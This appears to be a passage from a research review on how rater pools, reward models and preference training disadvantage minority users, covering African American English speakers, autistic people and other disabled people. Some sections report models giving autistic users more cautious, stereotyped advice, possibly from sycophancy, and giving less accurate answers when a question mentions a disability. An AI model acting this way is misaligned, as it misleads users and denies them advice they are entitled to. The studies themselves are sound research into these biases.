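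Better statistics can recover some of the dissent. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a model that uses raters' backgrounds to separate spam from systematic disagreement. In simulations where a minority supplied a quarter as much data as the majority, the model recovered most of the minority's true labels, though less accurately than the majority's. Some items had too few minority raters to tell disagreement from spam. The method also works only if someone has recorded the relevant trait.

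### What a deliberately varied pool flags

Dissent can't be preserved if nobody in the rater pool would object. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, built the DIVE dataset to find out what a wider range of raters would notice. They recruited 637 people in roughly equal numbers from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. The raters judged 1,000 AI-generated images together with their prompts, and people from 20 to 30 of the combinations rated each image.

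Their quality control used a slower way to filter raters. Software flagged those who had rushed or had answered "not harmful" unusually often. A reviewer then read each flagged rater's answers and comments. A thoughtful explanation could keep a rater in, so sincere raters with odd views at least had their reasons considered.

Rastogi and colleagues compared the varied pool with two automatic safety classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, and with raters trained in safety policy. Of the 450 images chosen for possible bias or stereotyping, both classifiers and the policy raters passed 307, and all three flagged only 16. Measured against the pool's most common score, all three missed a high share of the harmful images in this category. The policy raters and LlavaGuard missed fewer of the violent and sexually explicit images. Using the most common score is still a kind of vote, so this improvement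 came from changing who was asked, with little change to how their answers were combined.

Rastogi and colleagues also simulated the small panels that developers typically use. They drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else, repeated this 100 times, and counted the images that the group flagged and the others passed in at least half of the draws. For South Asian, Latinx and Black raters, the count was between 24 and 28 of the 450 bias images for each group, or 5–6%. The researchers had favoured images on which earlier raters disagreed, so the share among ordinary images is probably lower.

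Background still only weakly predicts any one person's judgments. The probability that a Black rater scored an image as more harmful to themselves than a White rater did was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. In Li and colleagues' data on text prompts, raters' demographic and psychological traits alone explained about 2% of the variation in scores. Recruiting by demographic group brings in some missing judgments, but most disagreement lies within the groups. None of DIVE's 30 combinations distinguishes people by disability or dialect.

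### What the rater is there to do

Even if we knew that the third rater was sincere, whether the label should count would still depend on why it was collected. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have the authority to decide, as a representative sample of the public.

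| Rater's role | What a label outvoted two to one is worth | Is disagreement a reason to drop the rater? |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | Nothing, unless the designers would agree with it | Yes, if it is with the designers |
| Evidence about a fact | As much as the rater's knowledge of the matter | Only if it reveals ignorance or carelessness |
| Evidence about a community's views | One person's share of the total | No |
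| Authority as a representative | A vote that may lose | No |

OpenAI's early work on InstructGPT fits the first row. Coyne quotes its researchers as saying openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened candidate raters partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. If the goal is to match the researchers' preferences, a dissenting label is an error. The same screening becomes a problem when a company claims to reflect the public. Coyne attributes the neglect of minority preferences partly to this mismatch between the aim of representing a population and the use of methods meant to reproduce the designers' preferences.

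Majority voting is defensible for questions of fact. If three raters judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time. But this calculation doesn't hold when raters lack the same knowledge. If two of the three don't know that a community uses a slur affectionately, they will make the same mistake and outvote the one who does know. Coyne treats offensiveness as a question about community standards rather than fact, so the labels should record the proportion of raters on each side. By that reasoning, HateXplain's majority labels are the wrong summary even if every rater was careful.

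Giving raters authority as representatives offers minorities limited protection, because a representative can lose a vote fairly. One defence of majority rule is that people who lose on some questions win on others, but someone whose needs are rare may lose nearly every time. Coyne allows that representation might then call for giving minority groups extra weight, but says that deciding how to combine the votes needs a further moral argument.

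He leaves decisions about style mostly to the designers, since the company owns the product and no objective fact makes one tone correct. That seems right for exclamation marks. But for the woman who loses track in long paragraphs, the length of an answer determines whether she finds out what to do about her tablets. Whether she can follow the answer is a question of fact, and her label is better evidence of that than the votes of a hundred people who read long paragraphs easily.

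## African American English in reward models

HateXplain, *PluriHarms* and DIVE don't record raters' dialects, but other researchers have changed the dialect of a text and checked whether a reward model's score changes too. Most of this work concerns African American English (AAE). More than 30 million people speak AAE, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026). AAE has a consistent grammar. "He be working", for example, means that he works regularly, and "What my partner iPhone PIN?" follows rules that mainstream English lacks.

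The best-known evidence of prejudice against AAE comes from finished language models. In *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions About People Based on Their Dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models matched texts in AAE and mainstream English and compared the models' judgments of the writers' character, employability and criminality. The prejudice against AAE writers persisted even in models that showed less overt racial bias. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found that the bias grows when a model compares an AAE tweet directly with a mainstream one. Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in increased the bias, contrary to earlier findings.

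Those were judgments about people, but a reward model scores answers. It could fail an AAE speaker by ranking answers less accurately when the question is in AAE, or by giving low scores to answers written in AAE.

### A benchmark rewritten by rule

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 reward models on RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. People chose the better answer for some prompts, and for others it is the one written by the stronger of two models. Five of the 17 were assistants trained by direct preference optimisation, where an answer's score is the change in its probability during training.

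The researchers removed programming questions, leaving 1,843 items. They converted the prompts and answers into AAE with ten grammar rules and ten rules that respell words to match pronunciation. When three AAE speakers had judged the grammar rules earlier, a majority accepted each rule's output at least 91% of the time. AAE-speaking linguistics students had rated the respelled texts 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

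On average, the reward models scored the better answer higher 78% of the time on the original items and 74% of the time on the African American English (AAE) versions, a difference of about 70 more wrong choices per model. Accuracy fell for all 17 models, by up to 7 points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. When one prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, the model correctly scored a refusal above the reply "1234" in mainstream English, but below it in AAE. These results don't show whether dialect changes what finished assistants refuse.

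The eight failures that Mire and colleagues list also show a weakness in the test. In four of them, the rules left the prompt unchanged, so the user's dialect can't have caused the error. For one of these prompts, "Divide 45 by 9", the rules turned the correct answer into "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", and the model scored it below the wrong answer, "22.5", which has no words to respell. The rules introduce more of these distortions into longer answers, so some of the lost accuracy may come from damage to good, detailed answers.

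The test also changed the prompt and the answers together. In practice, an AAE speaker usually writes in AAE and the assistant's candidate answers are all in mainstream English. Accuracy in that situation could be higher or lower than 74%.

AAE speakers also didn't choose between the answers. Mire and colleagues assumed that whichever answer was better in mainstream English was still better after the rewriting, so their result can't show that a majority outvoted AAE speakers, as one outvoted the users who needed answer B. They consider the scarcity of AAE in preference data a plausible explanation. They used a classifier that estimates how strongly a text resembles AAE, from 0 to 1. The public preference datasets behind these reward models averaged between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.39 for AAE that people had written themselves. The rule-based rewriting raised the score of the benchmark's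 answers only from 0.06 to 0.10, so the rewritten answers resembled AAE only weakly, and some were garbled.

### Human-written AAE gives a different result

Mire and colleagues found that, on the rewritten benchmark, all 17 models scored mainstream texts higher on average than AAE versions of the same texts, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. For paired comparisons, an effect size is normally the average gap in score divided by the standard deviation of those gaps. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the mainstream version scores higher in about two thirds of pairs at an effect size of 0.44 and in about 85% at 1.03.

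They then scored 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly tweets in AAE with mainstream translations. Here 11 of the 17 models scored the AAE version higher on average, nine of them by a statistically significant margin, while the other six still scored mainstream English higher. Effect sizes ranged from 0.65 in favour of AAE to 0.34 in favour of mainstream English.

A reward model that penalised AAE grammar itself should also have penalised AAE written by people. The uniform preference for mainstream English appeared only when software had written the AAE. Much of that preference may therefore be a reaction to odd spelling and broken sentences. The altered copy was the AAE text in the benchmark but the mainstream text in the human-written pairs, so a model that gave altered text lower scores, whatever its dialect, would produce both results.

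The human-written test also has problems, because its texts were mostly social media posts with no prompt, unlike the answers that reward models normally score. Mire and colleagues think this mismatch explains part of the reversal, so they gave more weight to the benchmark. They also checked whether texts the classifier rated as more like AAE received lower scores. Among the human-written texts, these scored lower with nine models and higher with eight. That comparison mixes texts on different subjects, so it is weaker evidence than the pairs. Together, the results show that dialect can strongly affect reward models' scores, but not that the models consistently penalise the AAE people actually write.

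### Should the reply match the user's dialect?

In the third experiment, the prompt stayed fixed and only the dialect of the answer varied. All 17 models scored mainstream answers above AAE ones, with effect sizes of 0.34 to 0.85 for AAE prompts and 0.39 to 0.96 for mainstream prompts. An AAE prompt slightly weakened this preference in 13 models but reversed it in none. An assistant trained on these scores would learn to answer in mainstream English no matter who was asking. But the AAE answers again came from the rewriting rules, which produced words like "pussen" and "ufenize" that should score low in any dialect.

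A reply in mainstream English isn't necessarily a failure. *Finding a Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025), which Mire and colleagues cite, found that AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. Other research cited in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found that Black users want to choose when a model uses AAE, and that it hurts them when a writing tool corrects theirs. Someone who asks about blood pressure in AAE may be content with a mainstream answer, but they have a stronger complaint if an assistant replaces their AAE when editing a letter to their sister.

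### A small preference that changes with the task

Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten newer reward models from three developers on ReDial, a set of about 1,200 reasoning problems that AAE speakers had rewritten in their dialect. Elle paired both versions of each problem with the same correct answer and compared the scores. Five models scored the answer significantly higher when the problem was in mainstream English, three when it was in AAE, and two showed no significant difference.

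Which dialect scored higher also depended on the task. Across the ten models, mainstream English scored 0.43 points higher on programming problems, while AAE scored 0.08 points higher on logic and 0.14 higher on planning. The difference on mathematics was not significant. The effect sizes for these differences were no larger than 0.25, well below the smallest that Mire and colleagues found on their rewritten benchmark. Two reward models from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) were built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one before and one after it was trained to follow instructions. The first favoured mainstream English by 0.41 points, and the second favoured AAE by 0.19.

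Even a consistent difference like this might not affect users, because training compares answers to the same prompt. If a reward model takes half a point off every answer to an AAE question, the gaps between those answers stay the same, and the assistant learns to give the same answers as it would without the deduction. Users would be harmed only if the dialect of the question changed the gap between the scores of good and bad answers, which Elle did not measure because it scored only the correct answers.

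Elle also scored individual fragments of words as answers to a question asking for "the greatest thing ever". Fragments that appeared only in AAE texts scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than those that appeared only in the mainstream versions. This counts against the idea that reward models simply penalise dialect words. But the fragments, which included "wanna" and "lil" on the dialect side and "Calculate" and "regardless" on the mainstream side, weren't matched in meaning. A word like "regardless" may score low because it is an implausible answer to the question.

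### Gaps that appear before preference training

The effect on finished assistants is clearer. On ReDial, nine instruction-tuned models lost an average of 3.09 percentage points of accuracy when the problems were in AAE. When Elle misspelled or translated the mainstream versions, they lost between 0.04 and 1.23 points. The misspellings included deleting 15% of the characters, so unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain the larger loss on AAE.

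In a separate test of eight models, including larger ones, every model did worse in AAE both with and without step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 91.1% to 88.0% with reasoning, and losses across all models ranged from 1.5 to 5.7 points. Some of the loss might come from rewordings that accidentally made a problem harder or less clear. Elle used a separate model to check that AAE and mainstream texts matched in meaning, but did so on two other datasets.

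To look for the origin of the gap, Elle tested nine base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no training on preferences, so raters' preferences can't have caused any difference found in them. All nine had a higher prediction loss on the AAE versions of the problems. This loss measures how low a probability the model assigned to each next piece of text. The average difference was 0.56 on a natural-log scale, which means the models typically gave each piece of AAE text a little over half the probability they gave a piece of mainstream text (e^−0.56 is about 0.57).

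One possible cause of the accuracy gap was the tokenizer, the software that splits text into pieces before a model processes it. Tokenizers split AAE into slightly more pieces, about 0.07 more per word. Elle fed nine instruction-tuned models text one character at a time, which removed the unequal splitting. The accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four. Unequal splitting when the models are used therefore isn't the main cause, although they may still have learned something harmful from it during training.

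Elle also calculated how each problem would change a base model's parameters if the model trained on it. Two problems that would push the parameters in the same direction have a similarity of 1. The AAE and mainstream versions of the same problem had an average similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated problems in mainstream English. Unrelated problems in this benchmark share much of their format, which probably raises their similarity. Still, a base model apparently learns something quite different from the same problem when the dialect changes.

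Elle concludes that the disadvantage builds up at every stage of development. The evidence is consistent with that, but it doesn't show how much each stage contributes. Elle trained no models and acknowledges that the experiments can't identify when the disparities arise. The accuracy figures come from models that had been through instruction and preference training, while the prediction losses come from models that had been through neither. A model can also assign a question a low probability and still answer it correctly.

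Tweets by AAE speakers, which are closer to everyday language than rewritten logic problems, also point to a gap in finished models. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* used 17,479 tweets from accounts that earlier work had linked to AAE speakers, mainly by location. Google's Gemini translated the tweets into mainstream English, and six instruction-tuned models classified both versions as positive, negative or neutral. The label changed with the dialect for 15–53% of the tweets. To exclude bad translations, the paper also looked at only the tweets that kept their label when Gemini translated them back into AAE and whose back-translations native speakers considered natural. Among these, 13–48% of the labels still changed between AAE and mainstream English.

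All six models also gave a mainstream continuation a higher probability than an AAE one, even after an opening in AAE. This is weaker evidence of prejudice than it looks, because a language model wrote the mainstream continuation while a person wrote the AAE one, and machine-written text tends to be more predictable to other models in any dialect. When asked to choose the better continuation, the models gave mixed results. Gemma 3 chose AAE after an AAE opening 63% of the time in the main test, but only 43% of the time on a held-out set of tweets from the same collection.

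### Following models through training

A bias in a reward model can also come from its base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) showed this for values, though not for dialect. Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and freedom, while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about love and relationships. The difference persisted when the researchers trained reward models from both families on the same preference data, and it also appeared in the base models' word probabilities. So when a reward model gives AAE a low score, we can't assume that the bias came from the raters.

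Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the causes in *Answering in the User's Variety*. They studied ten series of open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The base model first goes through supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate example answers, and then direct preference optimisation. Most of the series also have a final stage that rewards answers that software can check. Kou and colleagues measured whether replies matched the user's dialect, not whether they were correct.

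They wrote 287 requests in standard English and converted them by rule into AAE and five other varieties. Their measure is the difference in dialect features between the replies to the two versions of a request, divided by the difference between the requests themselves. A result of 1 means that the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means that the user's dialect makes no difference to the reply. Words copied from the request don't count. They also ran the test on 225 AAE tweets with human translations. One 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 2, gave these results:

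| Stage of training | British spelling | Rule-written AAE | Human-written AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, continuing the user's text | 0.136 | 0.022 | 0.080 |
| Base model, in chat format | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.150 |
| Base model, in a user–assistant transcript | 0.171 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.120 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| After preference training | 0.058 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
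| After the final stage | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.006 |

With human-written AAE, the base model matched the user's dialect to some extent in two of the three formats and hardly at all in the third, the transcript format. Supervised fine-tuning removed nearly all of this matching, so the model was already replying to AAE in standard English before preference training began. Preference training did, however, reduce the matching of British spelling by about half.

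The model could still write AAE. When Kou and colleagues asked for it, AAE features appeared at 57% of their rate in authentic text, compared with about 1% by default. Five commercial chatbots, including versions of ChatGPT and Claude, also barely matched AAE, scoring 0.009 or less. But they scored between 0.116 and 0.502 for Nigerian Pidgin, so chatbots don't inevitably answer everyone in standard English.

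Preference training may still push against AAE in ways that the replies no longer show. To check, Kou and colleagues took a standard reply and a version of it in the user's dialect, and measured how much training changed the probability of each. If g is the change in a reply's log-probability per token (a token is one of the pieces the tokenizer produces), their measure for AAE is

[g(AAE reply to AAE request) − g(standard reply to AAE request)] − [g(AAE reply to standard request) − g(standard reply to standard request)]

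The second bracket removes any general change in how likely the model is to write AAE. A negative result means that training worked against the AAE reply more when the user had written in AAE. Preference training produced a negative result in nine of the ten series. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the result was −0.018 per token, which adds up to −1.8 over a reply of 100 tokens. The odds of the AAE reply relative to the standard reply were then about one-sixth of what they would have been if the dialect of the request had made no difference to training.

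The measure was not detectably negative for British spelling in nine of the ten. That contrast might reflect the higher prestige of British English, or spelling might be easier to match than grammar. Supervised fine-tuning had a similar effect on AAE, at −0.015 in the same model. Kou and colleagues had predicted that the split between prestigious and stigmatised varieties would grow during preference training, but it did not.

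Preference learning therefore seems to reinforce a tendency from earlier training. This conclusion applies only to the dialect of the replies. The 3-point drop in accuracy could have developed differently, and finding out would require running the same reasoning test after every training stage. The base models' higher prediction loss makes it likely that they already had at least some of the accuracy gap.

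### Adding preference pairs in dialect

By an automatic count, only about 0.8% of the prompts in OLMo 2's preference data contained AAE or Singlish (colloquial Singapore English) grammar. Kou and colleagues repeated the preference training of a smaller, 1-billion-parameter version, adding pairs in which the preferred answer was in the user's dialect. This is the only experiment here that changes the preference data and observes the effect on dialect.

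Adding 1,000, 5,000 or even 20,000 pairs (14% of the data) did not increase matching on dialect features left out of the extra pairs. Matching rose in all four training runs only with 60,000 added pairs (a third of the data), and the average increase was just 0.043. The training also put dialect into replies to people who had written in standard English. Some replies to Singlish speakers contained more than nine times as many of the trained features as the users' own messages.

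A more careful mix of pairs worked better. It rewarded replies with about as much dialect as the user's message, and penalised both exaggerated dialect and any dialect in replies to standard English. Matching rose by 0.173, with no detectable spillover into replies to standard English. But the AAE replies contained only 17% as many of the trained features as the users' messages, and some dialect remained when users explicitly asked for standard English. On a larger model, Qwen3-8B, the gain fell to 0.017.

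## Autistic and other disabled people asking for help

Autism often doesn't show in a person's writing, whereas an AAE speaker's dialect can show in anything they write. An autistic person asking an assistant for advice therefore has to decide whether to mention being autistic. Some do, hoping for advice that fits them better, while others fear that the assistant will rely on stereotypes. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, measured how the advice changes when users say they are autistic.

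### Twelve stereotypes and six models

The first three of the experiment's six steps produced the scenarios. Wohn and colleagues collected twelve stereotypes of autistic people from earlier research, including that they are introverted, obsessive, dangerous and uninterested in romance. For each stereotype, they wrote a dilemma with two reasonable options. In the one for introversion, coworkers are going out for drinks, and a tired user asks whether to join them or decline. Six language models then each wrote 20 variations of every dilemma, making 120 scenarios per stereotype. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-V3, all well behind today's best.

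The fourth step checked that the scenarios tracked the stereotypes. The researchers added a sentence in which the user claimed either the trait or its opposite, such as "I have poor social skills" or "I have good social skills". The advice differed significantly between the two claims in 64 of the 72 combinations of stereotype and model. Without this check, a change in advice after someone disclosed autism might have had nothing to do with the stereotype.

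In the fifth step, each model answered every scenario ten times when told the user was autistic and ten times when not told. The last step tested whether the scenarios most sensitive to the trait were also the most sensitive to autism. The whole experiment produced about 345,000 responses.

Disclosing autism significantly changed the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations, by the paper's count (the p-values in its appendix give 35). Chance alone would produce three or four. Most of the changes came from four kinds of dilemma. Adding up the six models' answers gives these shares for the more cautious option:

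| Cautious option | Autism not mentioned | User says they are autistic | User claims the stereotyped trait | User claims the opposite trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline a social invitation | 35% | 74% | 55% | 19% |
| Stick with a favourite instead of something new | 42% | 82% | 69% | 31% |
| Stay home instead of going on a date | 34% | 46% | 54% | 33% |
| Let an offence go instead of confronting someone | 36% | 43% | 44% | 45% |

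Some models' advice changed much more than the average. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining the invitation 15.5% of the time when the user didn't mention autism and 74% of the time when they did. DeepSeek-V3 advised sticking with a favourite 20% of the time without disclosure and 73% with it, and Llama 4 Scout's rate of advising users to skip the date rose from 49% to 69%. The paper also reports φ, a measure of association that is 0 when disclosure makes no difference and 1 when it completely determines the advice. φ ranged from 0.28 to 0.59 for invitations and from 0.37 to 0.55 for favourites, but was at most 0.20 for dating and 0.13 for confrontation. Advice about intellectual challenges, honesty and correcting a colleague hardly changed.

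These percentages don't measure how often real users get such advice, because language models wrote the scenarios and the models under test had to pick one of two options. In an ordinary chat, an assistant can discuss both options or ask how the person feels about going.

### A stereotype, or general caution?

In the first two rows of the table, saying "I am autistic" had a larger effect than claiming the stereotyped trait. For invitations, this was true of five of the six models, and the sixth gave identical results. If the models had only inferred that an autistic user was introverted, their advice should have changed about as much as when the user said so directly. Something else about the word "autistic" seems to make them more cautious.

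The confrontation scenarios support the same conclusion. Llama and DeepSeek recommended confrontation more often to users who described themselves as dangerous than to users who described themselves as calm, but less often to autistic users than to users who hadn't mentioned autism. So these two models apparently treated autistic users as people who should stay out of trouble rather than as dangerous people.

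Wohn and colleagues also conclude that stereotypes explain only part of the change. The correlation between a scenario's sensitivity to the trait and its sensitivity to autism averaged between 0.01 and 0.33, depending on the model. They suggest that the models may also treat autism as a medical problem, or sycophantically tell users what they assume an autistic person wants to hear. In the invitation dilemma, the user already says they are drained, which makes sycophancy easy.

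More cautious advice can be reasonable, since a loud bar after a long day may be harder on an autistic person than on their colleagues. The case for caution is weaker for dating. Wohn and colleagues cite research finding that autistic people are about as interested in romance as others but have fewer opportunities for it. An assistant that tells more of them to stay home reduces those opportunities further.

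### "Affirming" or "infantilizing"

Wohn and colleagues interviewed 11 autistic adults in the United States to find out whether they welcomed the changes. The interviewer was also autistic and said so at the start. Each participant saw three bar charts showing how disclosure had changed the models' recommendations, and three pairs of written answers to the same question with and without disclosure.

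Some participants found the cautious advice affirming, and others found it infantilizing. The paper doesn't count how many felt each way, and a count might mislead, because the same person could welcome caution in one situation and resent it in another. One woman appreciated the caution because she didn't want anyone to push her into burnout. Another was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking someone out. A man thought that advice made some sense, but he was also one of the three participants who found the tone of some answers infantilizing.

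The format also affected their reactions. Several participants suspected prejudice when they saw the bar charts, but judged the advice more kindly after reading a model's reasons for it. Those reasons may have been good or just persuasive. A real user sees only the answer and its reasons, so they never learn that the model would have advised most other people to go.

Participants also noticed that disclosure made the answers more specific and added concrete steps, which several liked. One called the default answers "word vomit". This evidence is weak because the researchers chose the examples by hand, but it suggests that users who disclose may get a more usable answer based partly on guesses about autistic people, while those who don't get a default answer written for someone else. Most participants said they would disclose anyway, and only one said he wouldn't.

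The problem extends beyond autism. *AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) tested 21 models on pairs of questions that differed in whether they mentioned a disability, covering nine types of disability. When a question mentioned a disability, the answers tended to be more negative in tone, more stereotyped and less accurate. The effects were strongest for hearing, speech and mobility disabilities. The loss of accuracy is harder to defend than caution, because wrong information doesn't benefit any user.

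### Stating a need instead of a diagnosis

Users can try to avoid the bind by saying what they need without saying why. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States, most of them experienced users of AI assistants. When asked whether they had told an assistant about their disability, six first described an instruction they had given it. A blind participant asks for answers without stray asterisks, which a screen reader would read aloud. Another participant asks for wheelchair-accessible outings but has never named their condition.

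Participants named a diagnosis when the question was medical, or when they expected the name to save them a long explanation, which it sometimes didn't. A participant with spinal muscular atrophy told an assistant about the condition and assumed it would infer that they couldn't stand, but it warned them not to stand up too quickly while taking a medication. Another assistant suggested a walk even though it had information about the user's muscular dystrophy. These assistants inferred too little from a diagnosis, whereas the models in Wohn and colleagues' experiment inferred too much. Stating a need directly leaves less to infer, although assistants sometimes ignored stated needs too.

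Stating needs also takes work. The assistant doesn't ask about them, so users have to think of everything in advance. Assistants that remember earlier conversations reduce this work, and seven of the twelve welcomed that. For people who type slowly, memory is an accessibility feature because it saves them from repeating themselves.

But memory also carried the information into places where it didn't belong. Taheri and colleagues describe three patterns:

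- An assistant applied one fact everywhere. It had learned that a user's caregivers help in the morning, and it now ends every reminder to drink water with advice to have them loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver is there.
- An assistant attributed someone else's information to the user. One participant does research for clients, and the assistant concluded that they worked at their clients' organisations.
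- Information leaked between topics that the user had kept apart. A participant looking for somewhere to have dinner with a friend heard that the restaurant didn't suit their diet.

Most participants found such errors annoying rather than hurtful. Some kept separate accounts for different purposes or regularly checked what the assistant had stored, which takes skill and time that many users don't have. Four of the eight who discussed a "remember this" switch for each message rejected it, one because they couldn't predict when a fact would become relevant. Only one of the twelve participants reported being neurodivergent (a term that covers conditions such as autism, ADHD and dyslexia), so the interviews provide little evidence about whether autistic users can avoid the stereotyped advice in these ways.

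### More structure, but the same advice to blend in

Gupta and Buryi (2026), in *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, tested whether describing a neurodivergent user to a model changes the substance of its answer or just the surface. They gave 24 prompts to a GPT-5 chat model and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both newer than the models Wohn and colleagues used. Each model answered every prompt with no background, with a profile of the user, and with the same profile plus four instructions on how to adapt. They used four different profiles and collected 576 answers in total.

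The profile alone added about 39 tokens and 1.6 headings to the average answer. With both the profile and the instructions, answers gained 84 tokens and 2.2 headings, and each numbered step became 12.6 words longer. Hedging words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" fell by more than 75% in both conditions. Gupta and Buryi conclude that the models reorganise their answers rather than just changing the tone.

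However, the profiles stated the user's preferred format and level of detail as well as their neurotype. The models may have followed those preferences, as they would for anyone, so the test can't show the effect of a diagnosis alone. More structure also isn't always what the person needs. A longer answer with more headings would be worse for the woman with the blood-pressure tablets.

The clearest result concerns masking, which means hiding autistic or similar traits to pass as typical. Psychologists have linked masking to poor mental health. Two language models scored how strongly each answer encouraged it, from 0 to 4. Adding a profile with the user's neurotype barely changed the average scores, which went from 0.56 to 0.58 for Claude and from 0.78 to 0.76 for GPT. With the added instructions, the averages fell to 0.31 and 0.50. One of those instructions explicitly told the models not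 to advise masking, so the drop shows that they can follow it.

It is less clear whether the instruction is good for users. In one prompt, a user whose boss wanted them to "read the room" asked how to act more normal. Both models gave practical advice about meetings when they had no background, but with the instructions, both told the user that acting normal wasn't the goal. Some people would find that a relief, but one of Wohn and colleagues' participants wanted a setting for getting along better among non-autistic people. A rule against such advice also rests on an assumption about what neurodivergent users want.

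No neurodivergent people rated the answers. The two judging models' ratings also differed on which answers were infantilizing or stereotyped, so the low scores for those faults are not very reassuring.

### The disabilities that general answers leave out

Disabled people also depend on advice that assistants give to others, such as employers and architects. In *Who Gets Left Behind?*, Dash, Bangera and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models 35 general questions about accessibility, such as how to make workplaces more welcoming to disabled people. GPT-4.1 then checked which of nine disability categories each answer covered and scored the detail from 0 to 3.

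The average answer covered between 44% and 64% of the categories, depending on the model. Averaged across the models, 84% of answers covered vision and 81% mobility, but only 56% covered the category containing autism and ADHD, 43% mental health, 26% genetic and developmental conditions and 24% speech. The categories differed even more in how much detail they received. GPT-4.1's own answers earned the top score on vision for 12 of the 35 questions, while no model earned the top score on autism and ADHD for more than one question.

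Depression and anxiety are far more common than blindness, so rarity in the population doesn't explain this ranking. A likelier reason is that people writing about accessibility focus mainly on ramps and screen readers, and so would rarely mention depression or anxiety.

Some of the gaps may be reasonable. A good answer about designing a public square needn't mention all nine categories, and Dash and colleagues cut answers off at 512 tokens, leaving little room for detail on each. When they listed the categories in the prompt and asked four mid-sized models to cover all the relevant ones, coverage rose by only 3 to 5 percentage points. The length limit may have kept the increase small, or these models may have been able to generate little about the neglected conditions even when asked.

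### Who recognises ableist language

Platforms use AI to moderate comments about disabled people, so it matters whether models recognise ableism (prejudice against disabled people). Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, collected 200 social media comments, 175 of them ableist. The comments were rated by 130 disabled people, 60 non-disabled people, three toxicity classifiers and four language models.

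On a ten-point scale, disabled people rated the toxicity of the ableist comments at 7.1 on average, and non-disabled people rated it at 6.0. The language models' average ratings ranged from 5.3 for Gemini to 6.9 for Llama, and the classifiers' from 3.3 to 4.0. The gaps were widest for comments that sound friendly. For example, disabled raters gave 9.7 to a remark that autism is a gift because it makes you smart, while GPT-4 gave it 3.8.

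The classifiers' low average scores are a smaller problem than they appear, because a platform can lower its threshold for removing comments, and two of the three classifiers ranked comments fairly similarly to the disabled raters (correlations of 0.56 and 0.57).

The language models did better when the question was about ableism instead of toxicity. GPT-4's average rose from 6.3 to 7.7 and Claude's from 6.5 to 8.2, both above the disabled raters' 7.2, while Gemini stayed low at 5.5. Most of the models could evidently detect the prejudice, but their toxicity scores didn't fully reflect it. Some also detected ableism where there was none, as in a comment pointing out that a certain word is a slur against people with dwarfism. Disabled raters gave the comment 1.3 for ableism, but Claude gave it 6.6 and Llama 6.0. A moderation system that relied on those scores could remove disabled people's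 own objections to ableism.

Participants also criticised the models' explanations of ableism as generic, clinical and judgmental. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*. About 106 disabled people compared two sets of notes on ableism in a short story, one by GPT-4o and one compiled from other disabled people's comments. They agreed with both sets equally often, about 72% of the time for individual sentences. Overall, 43.9% preferred the AI's notes, 23.4% preferred the human ones, and the rest had no preference.

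But the human notes combined many people's comments. The researchers included any phrase that at least two people had marked for a similar reason, used GPT-4o to draft summaries of the explanations and corrections, and edited the drafts to restore the original wording. Readers complained that the result was wordy and that its corrections didn't match its explanations, which are typical faults of a text merged from many authors. They praised the AI's notes for being clear and consistent. The comparison therefore shows that readers can prefer one coherent set of notes to a pooled set, but not that AI understands ableism better than a disabled person does.

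The disabled people who supplied the original comments often disagreed about which sentences were ableist. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement ranged from 0.18 to 0.40, depending on the disability in the story. It was 0.18 for the story about autism.

### Is preference training the cause?

None of these studies isolates preference training as the cause, because they tested only finished models and classifiers. Wohn and colleagues suggest that preference training helps set how cautious a model is, but they didn't compare any model before and after that training. They also cite earlier work that found stereotypes of autism in word embeddings, the numerical representations of words that software learns from ordinary text. Such stereotypes can therefore arise without raters choosing between answers.

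*Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (2026) argues that preference data encodes the norms of the majority, so training penalises neurodivergent ways of communicating. However, the paper sets out to answer a different question: when a model rewrites text as an autistic persona, does any distortion come from the persona or from rewriting itself?

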